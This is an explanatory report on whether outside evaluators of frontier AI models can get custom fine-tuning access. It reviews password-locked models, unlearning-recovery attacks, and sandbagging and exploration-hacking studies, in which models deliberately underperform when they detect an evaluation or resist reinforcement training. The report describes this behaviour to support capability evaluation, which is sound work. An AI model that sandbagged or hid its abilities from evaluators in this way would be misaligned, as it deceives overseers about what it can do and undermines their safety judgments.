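# Fine-Tuning Access for Outside Evaluators of Frontier AI Models

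## What is custom fine-tuning, and why do outside evaluators ask for it?

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that its developer has already trained. Businesses use it to fit a general model to one job, such as sorting insurance claims or writing code in a house style. It also has a use in safety testing. When an AI company (a "lab") prepares a new model, independent organisations sometimes test whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These outside evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some of them want to train the model further on material they choose, as well as question it, to find out whether it can then do things it did not do when they only asked. This is custom fine-tuning, in which someone outside the lab chooses the data or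 the objective.

This report concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many, including the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed, meaning that the lab keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders send it text and receive text back through an API. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, but an evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to fine-tune a closed one.

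### Weights, pre-training and post-training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The model computes those probabilities using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wanted, and the gradient of the loss shows whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce it. The training program changes all the weights at once, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

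In pre-training, the lab trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model's weights come to encode facts, programming languages and styles of argument, along with material that nobody wanted there. The lab then does its own fine-tuning, known as post-training, to teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems at length, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse harmful requests. It may also add safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Releasing the model to customers or the public is called deployment. The lab's own staff may already have been using the model for some time before then, which is called internal use.

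Post-training changes which abilities a model shows, but it does not reliably erase the others. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues pointed out that abilities developers have tried to train away can return through jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) or after further fine-tuning on a few examples. They therefore wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune models to search for dormant harmful capabilities.

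### Three ways to fine-tune

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists three forms of fine-tuning that an outside researcher might want.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies prompts with example answers, and training pushes the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the usual loss is

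$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example answer, given everything before it. The more probable the model makes the example answer, the lower the loss.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected score. This method needs no example answers, so it suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as getting a program to run. It works badly if the model never succeeds, since the grader then has nothing to reward.

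With a custom loss function, the evaluator also writes the training objective. Bucknall and Trager describe a standard supervised loss with extra terms that penalise or encourage certain behaviour. An evaluator might add a term that keeps the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks close to the original, so that training changes only one skill.

An evaluator can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Through a fine-tuning API, the evaluator uploads data, the lab's machines run the training, and the evaluator gets a tuned model to query. The lab can train an adapter (the best-known type is LoRA), which is a small set of new weights that sits on top of the frozen original and costs far less to train and store than a full new copy of the model.

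### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model can find and exploit flaws in software. It has 250 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The evaluator first sets aside 50 of the challenges as a test set and keeps them out of training, because repeating answers seen in training wouldn't show that the model can solve the challenges. It holds back another 30 for choosing among training runs. For the remaining 170, it collects worked solutions, which record the commands a skilled person typed, the output, and the reasoning that led to each next command. Then it runs the model, as the lab supplied it, on the 50 test challenges, using the best prompts and tools it can devise. Suppose the model solves 10.

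The evaluator then uploads the 170 solutions, chooses settings such as the size of each weight update and the number of passes through the data, and starts the training run. It will probably have to do this several times. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning code and settings often take weeks or months of testing to get right, and that auditors would avoid much of this work if they had the developer's own. A badly configured run can leave the model no better than before, or worse, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the run was at fault or the model had no more ability to show. So the evaluator tries each tuned version on the 30 spare challenges and keeps the best. Using the test set to choose would inflate the final score.

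Last, the evaluator runs the chosen version on the 50 test challenges, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts as before. If the tuned model solves 22, the first score understated what the model could do after modest effort. This is called under-elicitation, and capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the tuned model solves 11, the evaluator has some evidence that the original score was near the model's real limit, though a better training run might still produce a much higher score.

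In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They relied mostly on reinforcement fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, they trained mainly on high-school and university-level capture-the-flag challenges, used a public set called Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They did this work inside OpenAI, with the company's own training software.

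A higher score after fine-tuning may mean that training drew out a skill the model already had from pre-training, or that it taught the model a new one. Bucknall and Trager think fine-tuning matters most to evaluation if it draws out existing skills, and 170 examples are few for learning hacking from scratch, which supports the first explanation. But I would not dismiss the second possibility as irrelevant to risk.

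If customers can fine-tune a model, or thieves could steal its weights and do the same, then the danger includes harmful skills that a little training can add. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates fine-tuning access as especially valuable for models that users can modify.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes using the same before-and-after comparison to check whether adapting a model to a new task has weakened its safeguards. Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Training the model on correct solutions might overcome this where prompting does not.

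### Why a helpful-only model is no substitute

A lab can instead offer evaluators a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When a model refuses a question, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have answered it. Charnock and colleagues agree that querying a helpful-only version gives a better idea of the upper bound on dangerous capabilities.

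Refusal is only one cause of a low score, though. A model might attempt a hacking challenge but stop after three failed commands, misuse the debugging tool, or never apply a technique it can describe well when asked. Removing refusals fixes none of these problems, because it gets the model to attempt the task without training it to use the skill it fails to show.

Wallace and colleagues distinguish anti-refusal training from domain-specific training. Their anti-refusal training rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. Their domain-specific training then aimed to make the model better at biology and hacking. The biology tests show why anti-refusal training could not replace domain-specific training. The ordinary model scored zero on a set of long-form questions called Gryphon Free Response because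 it refused to answer. On the other three biology benchmarks it refused little, since most of the questions were not openly malicious, so anti-refusal training could do little to raise its scores. The team also mixed anti-refusal data into the biology training, which makes sense because a model that has improved at biology but still refuses will score no better.

A fine-tuned model may differ little from a helpful-only one if the lab's own post-training was already thorough. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected targeted gains in the areas they trained, but no dramatic shift in gpt-oss's general capabilities. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only model has to trust that the lab's training already brought out the skill in question.

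### The ladder of access

People who write about AI audits describe how much of a system a tester can access with three terms from software testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box). Charnock and colleagues sort the main kinds of model access as follows.

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| No access before release | Test only the public product, once it is out |
| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints (saved versions from different moments of training) and raw written reasoning; switch safety classifiers on or off |
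| Grey-box | Fine-tune on custom data; see the probabilities of output tokens; change how the system picks tokens; observe some internal activations; see the classifiers' responses |
| White-box | Fine-tune with a custom loss function; view and change activations and gradients; inspect the classifiers directly |

Helpful-only access and custom fine-tuning are thus different levels of access, and fine-tuning itself covers two levels. An evaluator who supplies only data can leave the lab's training procedure unchanged, while one who supplies a loss function needs the lab to run an outsider's objective within that procedure. Reinforcement fine-tuning isn't listed separately, but it seems to fall between the two, since the evaluator's grader sets the goal and the lab's algorithm turns scores into weight updates.

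The labels are less settled than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues' general definition puts fine-tuning under white-box access, as Casper and colleagues had done, and only their table splits it between categories. Tlaie and Farrell call fine-tuning evaluation "light-grey-box". Researchers also classify access to a model's written reasoning differently, with Charnock and colleagues calling it black-box and Brundage and colleagues calling it grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell from a lab's announcement that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access" whether that access included any training.

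### An old request

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers, four of whom worked on evaluations, about the access their work required. Interviewees reported that for many evaluations they only needed to send prompts and collect answers cheaply and in bulk. One spoke of "lots of low-hanging fruit" in that kind of testing. Some still wanted fine-tuning, because a model may exhibit certain capabilities only after it. One researcher's project depended on it because it studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Another wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning. Even researchers who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not be sure what it did to the model.

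Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs build research APIs with supervised fine-tuning "at a minimum", and with more flexible forms of fine-tuning for trusted researchers who could show a need. Their sample of twelve interviews was small, and the models they discussed are long out of date. But evaluators' current requests rest on their expectation that prompting might not be enough for later systems.

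Timing matters to those requests because a result that arrives before release can still change whether and how the lab deploys the model. Yet Tlaie and Farrell found in 2025 that outside assessments were mostly limited to black-box access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that grey-box access was "clearly within reach", but that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. The basic tools exist, since OpenAI has let customers fine-tune both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through an API. It is therefore puzzling that labs tend to offer evaluators fine-tuning access only after a model's release, or not at all.

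## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting does not?

Lack of fine-tuning access matters only if fine-tuning reveals abilities that good prompting would miss. This is hard to check on an ordinary model because, if its score rises after fine-tuning, nobody knows what its real limit was beforehand. Researchers also know of only a few natural cases where a model had a skill that prompting failed to bring out. Most experiments therefore use models in which someone has deliberately hidden a skill, so the experimenters know how much there is to find.

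### Hiding a skill behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to answer that well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, so asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a working prompt exists but an auditor doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that auditor.

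To create a hidden capability, they trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The training data was

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\},$$

where $x$ is a question, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the weaker model's answer and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is the better one. The password lets the experimenters measure the model's ceiling. They then put the password aside and see how close each elicitation method gets to that ceiling. The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

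$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{locked}}},$$

where each $s$ is a test score. A method that finds nothing has $R = 0$, and one that finds everything has $R = 1$. The studies report scores and not this ratio, but it helps in comparing them.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on several tasks, including writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining bugs, and answering MLLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. On the bug explanations, the tuned models never reached the ceiling, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations closely.

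The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal a hidden skill, but weak evidence that prompting can't. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resistant to jailbreaks, and they call the models poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods.

### Why one demonstration can be enough

A locked model can already give both strong and weak answers, so training only has to change which kind it gives. It doesn't have to teach the model to program, which a single worked program couldn't do. Most tokens in a good demonstration are more probable when the model is giving strong answers, so switching to them lowers the loss quickly.

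This also helps explain why MMLU was slower. A demonstration program can be hundreds of tokens long, and nearly all of them show the model what a competent answer looks like. The answer to a four-option question carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the model can lower its loss by memorising it. Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar explanation.

### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

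Password locks are artificial, but developers do try to remove dangerous knowledge from models through "unlearning", which is training meant to erase one subject and leave the rest alone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to produce 65 versions. Each method was aimed at biology knowledge that could help someone do harm. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering.

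The table shows how the best version from each of four of the methods scored on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%. The last two columns show $R$, computed from those scores with the original model's score of 70% as the ceiling.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | $R$, prompts | $R$, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
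| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | n/a | n/a |

An evaluator who only prompted the first model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps restored most of that knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

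The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The prompt attacks even had an advantage in their data, since Che and colleagues optimised them on sample questions from the same test, while the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers or general text.

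These results matter for closed models too. Evaluators who search for harmful prompts learn only what the prompts they have tried will do, and someone may find a better one after release. Since fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much as the best prompt, Che and colleagues argue that evaluators can use it as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve. This is one way deeper access could reduce the number of missed capabilities, as Charnock and colleagues hope.

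### Prompting and training against models that sandbag

The best direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate a much smaller model. One, Cedar, did this on many tasks, while the other, Oak, did it only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The three harmless models had confusing features, such as switching languages mid-argument.

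The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It tried example answers and sixteen other system prompts, some apparently irrelevant, including Bible verses. Many of these raised the harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and different models responded to different prompts, so the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one. It classified one of the five models correctly and stated with confidence that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

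The team then had 80 more hours, this time with fine-tuning allowed. For each test, it trained repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model (a version of Claude) solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above even its password ceiling, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking and so missed Oak. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

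Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. The harmless models also sometimes improved, in one case by 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If so, training is more useful to an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be than to one who wants to know whether it was hiding something.

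One promising method involved neither prompting nor fine-tuning the model. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, gave Cedar high scores for deception before the team did any elicitation training. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result, partly because they also fired on harmless habits such as double negatives. A probe can suggest that a model is holding back, but it can't measure how well the model would do if it stopped.

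### When the training data is poor or off-topic

The good results above depended on correct demonstrations of roughly the right task. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, their locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own best performance. Adding more of the same data did not close the gap. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is likely to recur whenever a model is more capable than every person and system available to write its demonstrations.

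Training examples from a weak source can still be useful if someone checks them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) restored a hidden coding skill in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on quality-filtered answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different models and different ways of hiding skills, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that the correctness of the examples matters more than the ability of whoever wrote them. Filtering can't help, though, with problems that the weaker model never solves.

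The effect of training on off-topic data is harder to predict. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations from one branch of maths unlocked the others, and that unlocking could spread between subjects even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had not been part of the lock did little. Taylor and colleagues also had mixed results. Training on one science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training on reasoning or coding problems did not raise the hacking score of Oak, which held back only on hacking. An evaluator who trained Oak on general problem-solving, perhaps because good hacking demonstrations were expensive, would have reported a falsely low hacking score.

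Anti-refusal training failed on both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues found that it cut refusals to nearly zero but lowered scores on most of the tests. The method had worked in some earlier experiments, often with training data much closer to the test. This failure adds to the doubts about using helpful-only models as a substitute for fine-tuning, since a version of Cedar that never refused would probably still have sandbagged.

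### Models that resist reinforcement fine-tuning

An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations can use reinforcement fine-tuning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden performance on coding and bug explanations. It worked much less well on maths, where the locked model was imitating a system so weak that the model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, an advantage of

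$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every attempt fails, no $r_i$ differs from the average, all the advantages vanish (implementations avoid dividing by zero), and the scores teach the model nothing.

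Jang and colleagues asked whether a model could deliberately cause this by never trying the approaches that would earn a reward, which they call exploration hacking. They built "locked" versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, that held back on chosen tasks. On a coding test, the ordinary model passed about 65% of test cases, while a locked one passed about 20% when a cue suggested a safety evaluation. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised the score of a weakly locked version but not that of a strongly locked one, which still coded normally when the cue was absent.

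In a biology test with a search tool, training rewarded correct answers. The locked model became more accurate in contexts without the evaluation cue, but less accurate than before in contexts with it. An evaluator who saw only the contexts with the cue would see a failed training run and might reasonably conclude that the model could not do better.

Supervised fine-tuning recovered the skill in both cases. The strongly locked coding model needed about 100 training steps. For biology, accuracy under the cue rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps, which matched an unlocked model after reinforcement fine-tuning. The method avoids the obstacle because the trainer provides the correct answers, so it doesn't matter what the model would have tried by itself. Jang and colleagues treat this as a sanity check more than a solution, because complete correct examples may not exist for the capabilities that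 worry evaluators most.

Not all of the models Jang and colleagues tested resisted. On another biology test, reinforcement fine-tuning raised one model's score from 25%, the level of guessing, to above 50%, while the score of a model that underperformed in a different way did not change. They also examined current frontier models without any such preparation, and found that some would reason about holding back if they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues thought these models were limited more by a weak tendency to act on such reasoning than by a lack of ability to do so. They did not measure whether any of these models could keep holding back throughout real training.

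### Eliciting a skill or teaching a new one

Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking test with its password than without it. After training on one demonstration, it scored about 35 points higher, which gives an $R$ of roughly 2.7. The training must therefore have done more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak something, such as a reliable way to use the tools, or drawn out ability that the password did not unlock. The procedure may also have exaggerated the gain, because for each test the researchers chose the stage of training with the largest improvement on that same test.

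The contest also included tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent that always made the same moves in the same situation. After training on a demonstration game that contained a complete sequence of good moves, most of the models, including harmless ones, scored close to 100% because they had learned to repeat that game.

A control model can help with less obvious cases. Che and colleagues also attacked their original Llama model, and the best tampering attack raised its score only from 70% to 71%. So the fine-tuning data can't have taught much biology that helped on the test, and the 40-point gain on the Representation Rerouting model must have been almost all recovery. But they had the original only because they had done the suppressing themselves. An evaluator with a new frontier model has no copy that is known to be free of hidden skills. The blue team had to use a small reference model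 instead, and that model itself gained 10 points on some reasoning problems from a single demonstration.

How quickly a model improves during fine-tuning does not reliably show whether it is recovering a hidden skill or learning a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues' coding models recovered quickly, with 512 demonstrations doing little better than four. But recovering knowledge that was certainly present took hundreds of examples on MMLU, while models learned something new at tic-tac-toe almost at once. Transfer between tasks was not a reliable test either. The blue team hoped that gains from removing sandbagging would carry over to other tasks more than gains from ordinary learning do, but one coding example improved their harmless reference model's reasoning as much as a reasoning example did.

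Evaluators have no reliable way to tell how much of an ordinary frontier model's improvement after fine-tuning was elicited and how much was taught. They can limit the teaching by using very little data and testing on problems whose answers the demonstrations don't give away. The distinction matters most when an evaluator wants to claim that a model was concealing an ability.

### Where fine-tuning added little

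The main test on a model that was never locked is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, and its results were much less dramatic. Wallace and colleagues tried to match an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars for computing.

The tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests. But most of the improvement came because it stopped refusing and used a web browser better, which suggests that a helpful-only model with good tools would have shown much of the same improvement. The tuned model beat OpenAI's o3, an older closed model, on only one of four main biology tests, by one point. On further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about equal on average.

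Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model scored slightly higher on the professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither it nor the other models succeeded without hints in any of the five simulated networks, which required chaining together many steps. Refusals were not a factor, because gpt-oss had never refused these tests. The browser didn't help either, as the model didn't try to use it in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%.

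Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Fine-tuning did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, because gpt-oss had already received so much post-training.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other approaches to the hacking challenges, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None improved the score by more than four points. On the biology questions, taking the most popular answer from many attempts made no difference. Giving this model more computing at the time of use still looked more promising than training it further, at least in hacking, where success is easy to check and the model can try repeatedly. From a fitted curve, they estimated that it would solve 75%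 of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI thinks a model at that level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have brought out the most capability that fine-tuning could, because their training sets were small and their tools basic.

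The other studies also contain some counter-evidence. On the untouched Llama model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%, although this may be because the prompts used data more like the test. Prompting also raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, while its password raised it by 13, but the blue team couldn't distinguish the gain from prompting from similar gains in harmless models.

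### Do locked models resemble real ones?

Fine-tuning thus made a very large difference to models with deliberately suppressed skills, but only a modest difference to an ordinary model. Evaluators without fine-tuning access therefore lose more if a new frontier model is like the models with suppressed skills than if it is like the ordinary one.

Locked models probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a real model's abilities might depend on context in far more complicated ways. They had also trained their locked models intensively on the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover. To check whether late, shallow training explained their results, they trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the start. These took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the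 amounts were still small. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might adapt to training meant to stop it.

In other respects, the artificial models may be harder to catch than real ones. A real model might have to work out when and how to underperform in writing, where someone could read it. Cedar didn't have to, because its training taught it this directly. Jang and colleagues' models did reason openly about underperforming, and automated monitors caught them reliably. The unlearned models are perhaps the most realistic, because a developer could release a model in that condition believing the knowledge was gone.

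Some low scores reflect a missing skill rather than a suppressed one. If a model is bad at long hacking operations because it never learned to plan them, one demonstration would not be enough, and an evaluator would have to teach the skill at length. This probably describes gpt-oss better than suppression does. But gpt-oss is one model from August 2025, tested by its own developer in two subjects. No outside evaluator ran any of these experiments on a closed frontier model, and the gap between what prompting and training can find in such models is still unmeasured.

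## When do labs make fine-tuning available?

An evaluator who wanted to measure that gap without asking a lab for special access would have to use the fine-tuning service the lab sells to customers. These public services differ from private arrangements, in which a lab tunes a model with a chosen customer, and from labs' own internal training. OpenAI has the fullest public record. Until spring 2025, it opened new models to fine-tuning sooner and sooner after release, but it left out nearly all of its strongest models. It is now closing the service.

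### OpenAI's models, release by release

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to the company's API since October 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are older, so their release dates come from the names of their first versions (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314), which appear in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it has retired or plans to retire. "Never" means that OpenAI had not let the public fine-tune the model by August 2026.

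| Model | Released | Public fine-tuning opened | Who could tune it | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 1, 2023 | August 22, 2023 | API customers | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Never | Selected customers | – |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 20, 2024 | All paying developers | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | July 23, 2024 | All paying developers by August 20 | 0.2 |
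| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | April 14, 2025 | April 14, 2025 | API customers | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 14, 2025 | May 7, 2025 | API customers | 0.8 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Never | No customers on record | – |
| o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | May 7, 2025 | Verified organisations | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Never | Invited customers | – |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | November 2025 to July 2026 | Never | No customers on record | – |

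When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, it promised the same for GPT-4 in autumn 2023 (*GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*). It seems never to have opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to everyone, since its changelog has no such entry. Some customers must have fine-tuned the model, though, because OpenAI has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026.

The gap between GPT-4o's release and the opening of fine-tuning depends on which version is counted. Customers could tune only the version of August 6, 2024, which was two weeks old when tuning opened, but GPT-4o had been in public use since May. For a safety evaluator, the longer gap is the relevant one because the model could have caused harm from May onward.

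The delay between release and fine-tuning access fell to zero with GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's strongest model even in the week it came out. Two days later the company released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI claimed that they set a new standard in maths, science and coding. It opened the smaller one, o4-mini, to fine-tuning after three weeks and never opened o3. It had also not offered public fine-tuning for o1, its previous large reasoning model, or for GPT-4.5, which it called its largest and most capable chat model when it released a preview in February 2025.

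Customers also had fewer training methods for the reasoning models. In August 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* still listed the tunable models. The GPT-4.1 family supported supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o was still available for training with images. The reasoning model o4-mini supported only reinforcement fine-tuning. Sharma announced the o4-mini service on OpenAI's forum in *Fine-tuning updates*, describing it as the first chance to tune any of the company's reasoning models.

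OpenAI has apparently never sold supervised fine-tuning of a reasoning model to the general public. This seriously limits evaluators, because in Jang and colleagues' experiments supervised training recovered hidden skills where reinforcement training had failed.

### Customers with private arrangements

A few companies got more extensive fine-tuning than the public service allowed. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI's staff for several weeks to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. This "assisted fine-tuning", as OpenAI called it, included training settings that the API did not offer. For Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, OpenAI changed every step of the training process, adding legal material equivalent to 10 billion tokens. OpenAI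 had announced the custom models programme in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4.

Private customers also tested new services before the public could use them. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), a handful of trusted partners had been tuning the model for "the past couple of months", so they started around June 2024, a few weeks after its release. One of them, Cosine, built a software engineering assistant on a tuned GPT-4o. The assistant scored 43.8%, the best result reported at the time, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

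Cosine found a higher level of performance by tuning a closed model after the lab had released it. It is hard to say how much the tuning contributed, because Cosine's assistant also had its own tools and procedures, and OpenAI's announcement includes no score for an untuned GPT-4o using them. The test has also since fallen out of favour. But a dangerous skill could be discovered in the same way, after customers had already had the model for three months.

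Reinforcement fine-tuning went through a similar private stage. Sharma dates the trial programme to December 2024, four months before OpenAI released o4-mini. Participants in the programme presumably began with an earlier model, though some may have worked with o4-mini before its release.

OpenAI never widely released reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on its own platform. In October 2025, two months after the model's release, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* described the feature as a private beta, which the company was refining with dozens of customers "before wider release".

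### OpenAI winds the service down

In April 2024 OpenAI had been enthusiastic about fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API, and it expected that the great majority of organisations would one day have customised models. Two years later it decided to close the service, on a timetable that OpenAI set out in its notices to developers:

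| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the past 60 days lost the ability to train new ones |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers lose it too |

The July rule is probably harder on evaluators than on businesses. A company that has built a tuned model into its product queries it every day, and so keeps its access. An evaluator is more likely to tune a model for one study and test it for a few weeks. An evaluator that did its last such study in 2025 would have lost the right to train another model by the summer of 2026.

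OpenAI is also retiring the models themselves. It scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026. That was the only model on the platform open to reinforcement fine-tuning, so the public could use the method with OpenAI for about seventeen months. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on January 14, 2027. A tuned model shuts down with its base model, so a customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will have eight days to use it.

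This also affects results that evaluators have already published, because once the tuned model is gone, nobody can rerun the test or try a new one on it. OpenAI closed its first fine-tuning service in January 2024 and told customers that they would have to repeat their fine-tuning on newer models. This time, the public service has no newer model to move to. OpenAI recommended that customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano switch to GPT-5.4 nano, which they can't tune.

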